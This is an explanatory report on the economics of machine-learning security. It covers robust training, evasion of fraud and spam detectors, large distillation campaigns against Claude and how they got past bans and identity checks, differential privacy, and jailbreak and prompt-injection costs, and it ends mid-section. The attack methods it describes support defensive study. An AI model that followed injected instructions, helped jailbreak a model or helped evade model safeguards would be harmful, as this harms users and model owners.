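Suppose an error costs $10, 1% of inputs are attacks, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and robust training costs an extra $100,000. Over 10 million predictions, the training costs a cent per prediction, which lowers the largest accuracy loss worth accepting only from 0.95 percentage points to 0.85. Over one million predictions, it costs 10 cents per prediction. Robustness can save at most 9.5 cents per prediction, so the training would not be worth buying even if it didn't reduce accuracy. Large companies therefore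 have a much stronger case for robust training than small ones.

### Cheaper ways to stop the same attacks

A company can try to reduce p before it trains a robust model. Raff and colleagues sort attacks by their aim and by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and has its training data, a grey-box attacker knows some of the details, and a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the outputs.

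| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with training data (poisoning) | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Copying the model or extracting its data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" means the company can deal with the attack in other ways. Raff and colleagues call white-box attacks impractical because someone with that much access usually has an easier option. A person who could secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the written record. That leaves evasion by outsiders as the main reason to want a robust model.

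These ratings are judgements that Raff and colleagues based on rough values, such as "low" and "large", for each term in their equation. In their 2025 version, they keep the same ratings but add that these describe the average company. An attack that is impractical against most companies may be a real concern for one with determined enemies.

Even for evasion, Raff and colleagues recommend trying other defences first. A company can require a payment card or a security key before anyone can use the model, or add handwritten rules that are hard to get around. It can also retrain the ordinary model regularly, so that an attack stops working soon after somebody has paid to develop it. To guard against poisoning, it can digitally sign each training example together with its label, so that the signature no longer matches if anyone changes either.

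The earlier table shows how much such measures can matter. Suppose attack errors cost 100 times as much as others, and a card requirement cuts attacks from 0.1% of inputs to 0.01%. The most accuracy worth giving up for robustness then falls from 8.6 percentage points to 0.94, so a robust model that loses three points would be worth using before the change but not after it. The card requirement also drives away some honest users, so the company has to weigh that loss against the accuracy it saves.

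Raff and colleagues advise every company to have people carefully check a random sample of predictions. The results also give an upper limit for p. As with Deng's checks on automatic approvals, getting a low limit takes thousands of checks, and when attack errors are very expensive, a higher limit will not settle whether to harden the model. Checkers may also miss an attack if the alteration is subtle.

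Raff and colleagues examined eight cases described as real-world attacks on machine learning and found that measures other than hardening the model would have dealt with most of them. In the most expensive case, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's facial recognition system and stole $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office should have registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys.

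The antivirus company Cylance was an exception. Researchers took apart its product and found a list of harmless programs the detector was designed to let through. They then added text from those programs to malware, and the detector let it through. Cylance sold the product to the public, so it could not keep attackers away from it, and robust training was reportedly part of its solution.

Robust training therefore makes most sense when attackers can examine the model at leisure, because the company distributes it or somebody has stolen it. Raff and colleagues also recommend that governments, banks and companies that supply models to other businesses consider it, since attackers have the most to gain from attacking them. They suggest that other companies include robustness in their long-term plans. As a company fixes its easier weaknesses, fooling the model will eventually become the cheapest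 attack.

### How much accuracy robustness costs in practice

The break-even is useful only if the company knows z, and published results vary widely. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, a 2021 analysis of whether to defend image classifiers, notes that every countermeasure proposed by then had reduced accuracy on honest images. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks on a large collection of public image models. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000. The last two columns apply the break-even to their results, using the strongest attack on each kind of model.

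| Image set | Errors on honest images, ordinary and robust | Errors under attack, ordinary and robust | Break-even share of attacks, equal costs | Break-even share, attack errors cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0%, 12.3% | 98.4%, 29.5% | 8.4% | 0.09% |
| ImageNet | 24.2%, 28.3% | 71.1%, 36.5% | 10.6% | 0.12% |

If an error on an attack costs the same as an error on an ordinary input, about one input in ten would have to be an attack before robust models were worth using. If errors on attacks cost 100 times as much, about one in 1,000 would be enough. These figures are averages over models that different teams built for different purposes, so part of the difference in accuracy may have nothing to do with robustness. The attackers also could not query the model they were attacking, and would have done better with more access.

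Results are more mixed on tabular data, meaning rows of features such as an order's amount, device and delivery address. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained robust tree ensembles, a popular type of model, on four standard datasets. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 6.8 percentage points on three. On the fourth, a breast cancer dataset, it rose from 97.8% to 99.3%, which is only two more correct answers on 137 test cases.

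A company can get a quick estimate by removing every feature that an attacker could change and training an ordinary model on the rest. Changes to the removed features cannot affect this model. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) used this approach as a baseline on three datasets in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. In the table, guessing would score about 57% on the first task and 50% on the other two.

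| Task | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without changeable features |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Detecting payment fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Predicting loan defaults | 68.0% | 55.6% |

Removing the changeable features protects a Twitter bot detector with almost no loss of accuracy, so there is little reason to try anything more complicated. The same step leaves a loan model barely better than guessing. In cases between these extremes, a company may do better to keep the changeable features but rely less on those that are cheap to fake.

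### Training against an attacker with a budget

For payment fraud, the relevant limit on an attacker is how much a change costs. Research on images usually limits attackers to changes too small for a person to notice, which makes little sense for payments. As Kireev and colleagues point out, nobody can say whether changing the device from an Android phone to an iPhone is "imperceptible", and a thief would not care. A model trained against small changes to every feature will be too cautious about features that are expensive to fake and too trusting of those that are cheap to fake.

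Chen and colleagues build costs into models made of many decision trees, which are common in fraud and malware detection. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of tests, such as whether an account has sent more than 50 messages. Their method has three steps:

1. An expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. The two directions can differ, since adding an unnecessary component to malware is easier than removing one it needs.
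2. Each rating becomes a range within which the attacker can move the feature. The cheaper the change, the wider the range.
3. When the training software considers a test, it finds the cases that an attacker could move to the other side. It assigns each of these to whichever side makes the test look worse, and then picks the test that does best under these conditions.

In an illustration with six cases, the usual method finds a test that classifies all six correctly, but an attacker can get two of them misclassified, leaving four correct. The robust method picks a test that classifies five correctly whether or not anyone attacks.

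Chen and colleagues tested this on about 420,000 tweets with links, 44% of them malicious. Spammers can add hashtags cheaply, but some other changes would force them to rent more servers from hosts that ignore complaints. The table compares cost-aware models with models that assume every feature is equally easy to change. The last column gives the smallest total cost of evading each model, relative to the ordinary model.

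| Model | Accuracy | False positives | Cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 1 |
| Cost-aware, smallest attacker budget | 98.2% | 2.1% | 9.9 |
| Cost-aware, next smallest budget | 96.5% | 4.1% | 10.6 |
| Cost-aware, largest budget | 93.9% | 9.6% | 3.4 |
| Equal costs, small budget | 96.6% | 5.5% | 8.0 |
| Equal costs, large budget | 91.9% | 12.0% | 15.6 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the second cost-aware model, which makes evasion 10.6 times as expensive, but the marginal rule favours the first. The second raises the cost of evasion by only 7% over the first and wrongly flags another 20,000 of every million honest tweets. Training against the largest budget was worse in every respect, so a company should test several budgets instead of choosing the largest. The model with equal costs and a large budget was the hardest to evade, but it flagged 12% of honest tweets.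 Including costs mainly helps the company give up less accuracy for a given amount of protection.

The cost of evasion here is measured in points based on the experts' ratings. A tenfold increase may not stop a spammer whose original cost was almost nothing, so a company still has to convert the points into money and compare the result with what the spammer earns.

Kireev and colleagues work in money from the start, and consider two kinds of attacker. A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget and will make any change that gets past the model within it. A utility-bounded attacker looks at profit. If a successful attack gains g and the changes cost c, this attacker goes ahead only when

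g − c ≥ τ,

where τ is the smallest profit worth the trouble. This resembles the profit condition for a whole attack, but applies to a single payment. An attacker who wants to make at least $50 would spend up to $150 on disguising a $200 fraud and up to $1,950 on a $2,000 one.

In their fraud data, which cover about 600,000 payments, they priced a change of device at 10 cents, a new email address at 20 cents and a different type of payment card at $20, the last based on prices in criminal marketplaces. In the data on 300,000 loan applications, costs ranged from 10 cents for applying at a different hour to $1,000 for something like a fake diploma. Applicants could also improve their credit scores by paying to share a creditworthy person's account. Each $10,000 halved the distance to a perfect score, so raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 cost as much as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95.

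Kireev and colleagues attacked each model by changing one feature at a time, always choosing the change that moved the score most per dollar. With a $10 budget, enough only for a new device and email address, the attacks succeeded in an average of 45% of the fraud cases tried across three types of model. Against one of these models, a neural network, nearly every attack succeeded if the budget was large enough, and the average profit was $125. That figure is probably too high, because Kireev and colleagues counted the full payment as the thief's gain.

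This search is too slow to repeat for every training example, so Kireev and colleagues allow partial changes during training, such as half a change of card at half the cost. This lets them use the fast methods developed for images. The simulated attacker can therefore make every change a real attacker can, plus some that are impossible in practice. Each example gets the same budget when the attacker is cost-bounded, and a budget of g − τ, or zero if this is negative, when the attacker is utility-bounded.

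By choosing τ, the defender therefore decides which losses to tolerate. With τ at $200, training ignores attacks on payments below $200 and concentrates on larger ones, where a mistake costs more. On the loan data, even a τ of $1 million reduced the attackers' success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy.

### When the defender misjudges the attacker

Both kinds of training worked fairly well when the defender's assumptions about the attacker were correct. On the fraud data, attackers made substantial profits only if they spent more, or accepted a smaller profit, than the defender had assumed. But when the defender assumed a budget of $10 and the attacker had $1,000, the attacker still made large profits.

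Mistaking the attacker's aim could be worse. Training against attackers with a fixed budget did little to stop profit-seeking attackers on the loan data, and with one budget it increased their profits. On the fraud data it helped against them, but training with a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that removing the features attackers could change would have been better. Training against profit-seekers also gave reasonable protection against attackers with a fixed budget, so Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the defender does not know which kind to expect.

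In another test, the attacker could change the payment amount, which had been treated as fixed in training. Training against profit-seeking attackers still helped, but stricter training no longer gave consistently better protection.

A defender does not need to know the attacker's costs exactly. Kireev and colleagues note that a model that resists attackers with low costs will also resist those with higher ones, so a cautious defender can start from the lowest plausible figure. But a low estimate leaves the model fewer features it can rely on, which reduces accuracy. An estimate that is too high preserves accuracy but lets attacks through. Because attackers' costs can fall quickly, a company should repeat the estimate each time it retrains the model.

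### When both sides adapt

The break-even formula treats the share of attacks as fixed, but attackers may give up if a defence works and return if the company removes it. Game theory accounts for this by modelling the choices of both sides. In an invented example, an attack costs the attacker $10. If it succeeds, the attacker gains $100 and the company loses $100. A robust model stops every attack but costs the company $20 in lost accuracy for each opportunity to attack.

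| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Company loses $100, attacker gains $90 | Nobody gains or loses |
| Robust model | Company loses $20, attacker loses $10 | Company loses $20 |

If the company always used the robust model, attackers would stay away and the company would be tempted to switch back to the ordinary one, which would bring the attackers back. The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random. The company uses the robust model 90% of the time, so attacking gains nothing on average, and the attacker attacks 20% of the time, so both models cost the company the same.

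A low attack rate is therefore weak evidence that a company could do without its defence. If an attack in this game cost $1 instead of $10, the company would have to use the robust model 99% of the time, but the attack rate would stay at 20%.

Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) analyse a much larger game of this kind in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*. They collected 300 data points on accuracy, robustness and both sides' computing costs by testing combinations of attack and defence on image models. They calculated the best strategies for attackers with full, partial or very little knowledge, under a wide range of assumptions about costs.

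Merkle and colleagues found that a rational attacker may choose cheap attacks that researchers had dismissed as irrelevant. One such attack uses a single pattern that fools a model when added to many different images, so the attacker pays to develop it only once. A company that tests its model only against the most powerful attack could therefore misjudge the attacks it will face. Merkle and colleagues also found that a rational defender would hide as much as possible about its systems.

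### Whether to hide the defence

Fenaux and colleagues measured how much a defender loses by revealing only whether its model is robust. The attacker cannot query the defender's model, so they develop the attack on a substitute and hope it also works on the real one. Attacks usually worked better when the substitute matched the defender's model, with both ordinary or both robust. The table gives error rates on ImageNet for one of the nine attacks.

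| Attacker's substitute | Defender's model is ordinary | Defender's model is robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Robust | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the defender announces that its model is robust, the attacker uses a robust substitute and causes a 36.4% error rate. A defender that keeps its choice secret does best by using an ordinary model 22% of the time, which makes the attacker's guess less reliable and lowers the error rate to 36.1%.

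Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and image set, but never by more than 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the defender lost 0.18 points from disclosure on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. These losses are tiny compared with the benefit of the robust model. The game also counts only errors on attacked images, so it leaves out the accuracy that robust models lose on unattacked images.

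Hiding a defence helps more against attackers who guess wrongly about it. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on robust models caused an error rate of 29.5% with a robust substitute model but only 16.9% with an ordinary one. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by nearly 13 percentage points if attackers wrongly assume there is no defence. Well-informed attackers would expect a robust model and prepare for it.

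One argument for openness is that secrets get out. Cylance's customers had the detector on their own computers, and in another of Raff and colleagues' cases, a facial recognition company exposed its code and training data through a badly configured server. Security engineers have long followed the principle of Auguste Kerckhoffs, a 19th-century cryptographer, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Openness also makes it easier for outsiders to find weaknesses and report them before criminals use them.

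Disclosure can also deter attackers. This effect cannot appear in Fenaux and colleagues' game because its attacker always attacks. In the invented game above, secrecy costs the company an average of $20 per opportunity. Suppose the company instead announces that it will use the robust model for a random 91% of cases, without saying which. An attacker would then lose an average of $1 per attack, so a rational one would stay away and the company's cost would fall to $18.20. This works only if attackers believe the announcement and care about profit.

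A company can be open by publishing its general policy and letting outside experts test the system, while keeping back details that help attackers much more than customers. The email security company Proofpoint put information from its spam filter in the messages it processed, and researchers used this to build a copy of the filter and practise on it. Proofpoint would have lost little by leaving the information out. But when deciding whether a robust model is worth buying, a company should assume that attackers know about its defences, because it can't be sure how long a secret will last.

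## Deciding how much leakage to accept

Even when attackers cannot fool a model, each of its answers reveals a little about how it works and about the data behind it. The only way to stop this leakage completely is to switch the model off, so the owner has to decide how much to accept. Copying the model mainly hurts the owner, who loses sales to the copy, while exposing training data hurts the people in the data, such as patients or borrowers. An owner that counts only its own costs will therefore tend to protect its model better than it protects those people.

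### When copying a model pays

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour, or the numbers it learned in training, by sending it queries. In distillation, the copier trains a new model on the original model's answers. AI companies routinely use the same technique to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

A copier compares the cost of the answers with the cost of getting equally useful training data some other way. Copying is cheaper when

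Q(q + a/m) < B.

Q is the number of queries, q is the price of each, a is the cost of an account, m is the number of queries an account can make before the owner bans it, and B is the cost of the alternative. In an invented example, a copier needs 10 million answers at 5 cents each, accounts cost $20, and the alternative would cost $5 million.

| Queries before a ban | Account cost per query | Total cost of copying |
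|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 cents | $700,000 |
| 100 | 20 cents | $2.5 million |
| 40 | 50 cents | $5.5 million |

Copying stays cheaper unless the owner bans accounts within about 44 queries. An honest customer can easily send that many in an afternoon, so the owner would need a very accurate way to tell copiers from honest customers. B can also be small. Raff and colleagues point out that nobody has much reason to steal a model trained only on public data, since it offers no competitive advantage.

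The owner compares the profit a defence saves with the profit lost when it drives customers away. Suppose copying would cost the owner $2 million a year, and an identity check would prevent half of that. If the owner has 200,000 customers who each bring in $100 of profit a year, the check is worthwhile as long as it drives away fewer than 10,000 of them, or 5%. If copiers usually get around the check and it prevents only a tenth of the loss, the limit falls to 1%.

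A defence that only delays copying can still be valuable. The price of a given level of AI performance falls so quickly that a copy that arrives six months late may take few sales from the original.

### From one layer to 151 million exchanges

Early attacks on commercial language models were cheap but did not produce a working copy. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted one layer from each of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They estimated that extracting the same layer from the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack revealed some of the models' internal dimensions, which OpenAI had kept secret, but a competitor could not sell one layer on its own.

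Distillation produces something a competitor can sell. The AI company Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). Both describe campaigns by Chinese companies against Anthropic's Claude models.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 16 million |
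| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million |

The campaigns in the first row used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or one for every 670 exchanges. At an assumed 5 cents per exchange, Alibaba's campaign would have cost about $7.6 million, but the copiers may have paid much less. Anthropic says the services that resold access to Claude opened accounts with stolen cards and used logins stolen from real customers. When a thief pays with a stolen card, the AI company, as the merchant, usually bears the chargeback, so it can lose money on the queries as well as on the copy.

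According to the security and law site Lawfare, Google reported a smaller attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. At the same assumed price, those queries would cost $5,000.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It calls distillation "the core" of their strategy and says that it greatly shortens development and reduces the cost of training. A White House memo in April was more modest, saying that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals but sell for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

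China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless. A spokesperson said distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The US agencies also accept that distillation is legitimate, but they object to the scale, the false accounts and the breach of the American companies' terms.

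A count of exchanges measures how much a copier took, not the owner's financial loss. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese company that uses it secretly is not a lost customer. Anthropic loses money only when customers elsewhere choose the resulting model instead, and its February announcement does not estimate that loss. Governments also have concerns beyond the owner's losses. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales to China.

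### Limits, identity checks and bans

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account can send. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million queries a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. With a limit of 200 a day, it would have needed 15,000 accounts. At $20 each, the extra 11,500 accounts would cost $230,000, less than two days of queries at 5 cents each. The same limit would frustrate honest programmers whose software sends hundreds of requests a day.

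Identity checks make each account more expensive, so they work well with rate limits. If an account cost $200 instead of $20, 15,000 of them would cost $3 million. Anthropic has tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because copiers often used these routes to open false accounts. It has not said how many honest applicants gave up as a result. Checks on new accounts do little against someone who has stolen the login details of a customer who already passed them.

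Bans have a similar weakness. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests, which makes it harder to ban copiers without banning other users.

It helps to judge accounts together, because a request for careful data analysis looks ordinary until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. This kind of detection puts little burden on honest customers, who seldom send the same narrow request in such numbers. Speed also matters, since when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

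### Giving less away in each answer

An owner can also make each answer less useful to someone copying the model. A classifier, for example, might return only a label, such as "fraud", without a score. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) copied an image classifier that was 95.6% accurate. With 30,000 queries, an attack that saw detailed scores produced a copy with 87.8% accuracy, while a similar attack that saw only labels reached 78.1%. But a third attack reached 91.7% with only 8,000 labels, because it had images of the right kind to start from.

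Withholding scores therefore protects least against copiers who already have good data, and these are often competitors. It can also harm honest customers, because a shop that receives only the word "fraud" cannot set its own threshold or decide which orders to review first.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is especially useful for training a copy. Companies often show users only a summary, which makes it harder for users to check how the model reached its answer and does not fully protect the reasoning. Anthropic describes a company that tried more than 12,000 requests to find ways of extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. It could spread the small one-off cost of the search over every later query.

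### Altering answers to spoil the copy

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes altering a model's answers so that they are bad training material for a copy. A language model produces text in small pieces, choosing each according to a set of probabilities. The method uses a stand-in for the copier's model to estimate which pieces would make the copy worse at a task such as mathematics, and makes the original model more likely to choose them. The owner can adjust how strongly the method changes these probabilities.

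In one test of a distillation defense, the original model still got 70% of answers right, while a copy trained on its answers did worse than if it had never trained on them. Adding ordinary randomness to the answers harmed the copy as much only when the original's accuracy fell to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off as roughly a 40% loss of accuracy for the copy against a 20% loss for the original.

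Most owners would lose more than they gain from this defence, because every customer receives the worse answers. If an owner earns $100 million a year and the loss of accuracy drives away a tenth of its business, the defence has to prevent more than $10 million of losses from copying to be worthwhile. Some of the altered text was also visibly strange. One solution to a problem about a painter's earnings began with unrelated words, though its final answer was correct. An owner could lose less business by altering answers only for accounts it already suspects.

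The benefit may not last either. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that altering answers and summarising reasoning lose most of their protective effect if the copier trains its model further, as a serious competitor would. Altered answers had a lasting effect only when they reduced the original model's performance by 86%. The experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so the result may differ for larger systems.

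### Making copiers do more work

Dziedzic and colleagues propose a defence that makes a user's computer solve a puzzle by trial and error before the user can read the model's answers. The defence does not change the answers. Each step up in difficulty doubles the average number of attempts needed to solve the puzzle, but the model's owner can check a solution almost instantly.

To set the difficulty of the puzzles, the owner trains extra models on separate parts of its data and has them vote on each query. The answer reveals little about the data if the models agree, and more if they disagree. The owner adds up how much the answers to each account reveal and compares the total with a typical honest user's. The further an account's total is above that level, the harder its puzzles become.

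The table shows results for the same image classifier.

| Who sends the queries | Number of queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | Not applicable |
| Copier with unrelated photographs | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Copier with computer-generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
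| Copier with images of the right kind | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |

The puzzles barely affect honest users, but the same is true for the copier who makes the best copy. That copier's queries look just like an honest user's, so the extra models seldom disagree about them.

The large increases in computing time also look smaller when converted to money. If a computer costs 10 cents an hour to rent, 24 hours of puzzles cost $2.40 and 34 days cost about $82. To deter a company that expects to save millions, an owner would have to make the puzzles much harder, and honest users would then notice them too. The owner also has to pay to train and run between 50 and 250 extra models.

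A copier can weaken the defence further by using many accounts. With the settings in these experiments, an account 1,000 points above the typical total gets puzzles that take about 1,760 times as long as those for an account at the typical total. If the copier spreads the same queries over ten accounts, each is only 100 points above it and its puzzles take about twice as long. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest preventing this by basing each puzzle's difficulty on the current query alone, but they did not test the idea.

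### Putting a price on exposed data

Copying can also expose private information. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Some of the requests that Chinese companies passed on this way contained names, email addresses and company data.

The data used to train a model can leak too. An attacker may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or even recover part of it. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on this kind of leakage. Imagine two databases, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. A computation M meets the limit if, for every set of possible results S,

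Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

One person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. This factor is about 1.11 when epsilon (ε) is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1. A computation meets the limit by adding random noise, and a smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the result less accurate.

Training a model is also a computation. If the training meets the limit, no number of queries to the finished model can reveal more about a person than ε allows, because the limit holds whatever anyone does with the result. The limit does not prevent someone from copying the model, since a copier wants its general behaviour, not any one person's record.

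Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, show how to convert ε into money. Let E be the cost a person can expect from the release of the results even if their own record is left out. Including the record can raise this to at most e^ε × E, so the added expected cost is at most

(e^ε − 1)E.

They estimate E by multiplying the harm a person fears by the chance of it happening anyway.

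| What the person fears | Harm | Chance without taking part | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer learns that they smoke | $1,274 | 20% | $254.80 |
| An employer sees their college record | $12,500 | 0.1% | $12.50 |
| Someone publishes their film ratings | $2,500 | 0.01% | $0.25 |
| Someone identifies their anonymous account | $100,000 | 0.001% | $1 |

The smokers have the highest E even though their harm is the smallest. Their harm is small because an insurer could easily find out in other ways that they smoke. The chances are guesses, so E is only as accurate as those guesses.

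To choose ε, an organisation can compare the total added cost with the accuracy it gains. Suppose it wants to publish the share of 10,000 people who have some characteristic, and E is $5. Even without noise, the result would typically be off by about half a percentage point, because the 10,000 people are only a sample of the population. The last column includes this error.

| ε | Largest added cost for all 10,000 people | Average noise, in percentage points | Typical total error, in percentage points |
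|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $500 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | $5,300 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 1 | $86,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 adds at most $4,800 of expected harm and removes about two-thirds of the error. Raising it again to 1 adds up to another $81,000 of expected harm and barely changes the error, so 0.1 is the best of the three unless accuracy is extremely valuable. The calculation would be different for a complicated model, which usually needs much more noise than a single average.

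Hsu and colleagues imagine a researcher who pays participants, from a fixed budget, for the privacy risk of taking part in a study. They find that a study with differential privacy can be cheaper than one without it. In their film-ratings example, compensating 20,000 people in the private study costs about $40, while compensating 115 people in an ordinary study costs $575, because each of them faces a greater risk. These figures leave out the cost of recruiting people. Even at $1 per person, the private study would cost almost $20,000 more.

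A company that already holds the data can instead limit the added harm per person. In an example with 1,000 student records, Hsu and colleagues set this limit at $10. With E at $12.50, ε can be at most 0.59. They conclude that no ε could also give a result within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, but this is because, under their cautious formula for sampling error, 1,000 students are too few for that accuracy at any ε. By the usual approximation, a sample of 1,000 is accurate to within about 3 points, and the noise would add only 0.17 points of error on average, so the study looks feasible.

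The limit has to cover every release of the same data, because the epsilons add up. Ten releases at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 1. In the example with 10,000 people, the largest added cost rises from $5,300 for one release to $86,000 for ten.

### Why a large epsilon promises little

The bound grows so quickly as ε rises that it soon stops being useful. Suppose the $5 in the earlier example comes from a one in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000. The bound allows that chance to rise to about 15% at an ε of 5, and to almost 100% at 6.9. At 10, the formula gives an added cost of about $110,000 per person, even though nobody can lose more than $5,000.

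The actual harm may be far smaller, because the bound describes the worst case and a model with a large ε may leak very little in practice. But the owner can no longer use ε to show that. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a computation that publishes one of a million possible records. If a certain person is in the database, it publishes that person's record 99% of the time. If the person is not in the database, it publishes a record at random. This computation gives the person essentially no privacy, yet it satisfies differential privacy with an ε of 14.

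An owner who needs a large ε for accuracy should test the model directly. They can plant invented records in the training data, attack the trained model and count how many of those records they recover. This tests only known attacks, so it provides weaker assurance than a small ε.

### Who should choose epsilon

The owner benefits from a more accurate model, while the people in the data bear most of the risk. Left to itself, the owner will therefore tend to set ε too high, much as a card issuer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing fraud. Fines and compensation can shift some of the risk to the owner, but only if somebody discovers the leak and traces it to the model.

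According to *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy* (2020), the economists John Abowd and Ian Schmutte ask what ε a planner who cared about everyone would choose, and treat both accuracy and the loss of privacy as public goods. Accurate statistics can help everybody who uses them, and a single ε applies to everyone in the data. The planner would raise ε until the next gain in accuracy was worth no more than the added loss of privacy. This is the same marginal rule as before, but it includes harms and benefits that don't appear in the owner's accounts.

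Organisations have often chosen ε with much less analysis. Hsu and colleagues found published experiments with values from 0.01 to 7, often without explanation. One person's record can raise the probability of a given output by about 1% when ε is 0.01, and about 1,100-fold when ε is 7.

*On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) describes how the US Census Bureau chose ε for a project that preceded its use of differential privacy in the census itself. Staff prepared graphs of accuracy against ε and picked a value far higher than the inventors of differential privacy had envisaged. Graphs like these show how much accuracy a larger ε gains but express the privacy loss only as ε, so whoever chooses from them still has to judge how much that loss would harm the people in the data.

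## Language-model services: weighing misuse against refusals

A company that sells access to a language model also has to limit what people can make the model do. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get help the model's developer wants it to refuse, such as instructions for a cyberattack. The harm mostly falls on other people. A prompt injection is an attack on the user. The attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it.

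Companies train their models to resist both attacks, and they filter inputs and outputs. These defences also block some legitimate requests, so the companies face much the same decision as a card issuer. They have worse data, however, because they receive no equivalent of a chargeback when a jailbreak succeeds.

### Cost per successful attack

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which an attack works. For jailbreaks, this rate often hides progress in defence. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5, Xander Davies reported that his team had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, although better engineering had made the attacks much harder. The price of a successful attack can show that improvement even when the success rate stays at 100%.

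Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, define the cost per success as

average spend per target ÷ success rate.

The average includes what the attacker spends on requests that never succeed. For example, an attacker who spends an average of $2 on each of 100 harmful requests and gets answers to 50 of them pays $4 per success. If a defence cuts the successes to 10 and the extra failures raise the average spend to $3, each success costs $30. The ratio of defended to undefended cost is 7.5, although the success rate fell only fivefold. The attack is now worthwhile only if a success is worth more than $30 to the attacker, which is the earlier profit condition with both sides divided by the chance of success.

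Miah and colleagues used this ratio to test a defence that makes a small open model reason about where a conversation is heading before it answers. Across seven kinds of jailbreak spread over several messages, the attacks' average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. The cost per success rose by a factor of 3.1 to 122, depending on the attack.

The factor of 122 is uncertain because the attack behind it succeeded on only two of 120 harmful requests (1.7%). A third success at the same average effort would have reduced the factor to about 81. Miah and colleagues also measured effort in messages, attempts or rounds of searching, depending on the attack. Their ratios therefore show how much harder each attack became, but not which attack now takes the least effort.

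### Same success rate, different cost

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by the amount of computing they need. It counts the arithmetic operations that the attacker's software, the target model and an automated judge perform before half of a set of harmful requests have succeeded. The table compares a small and a larger version of the same open model, in trillions of operations per request.

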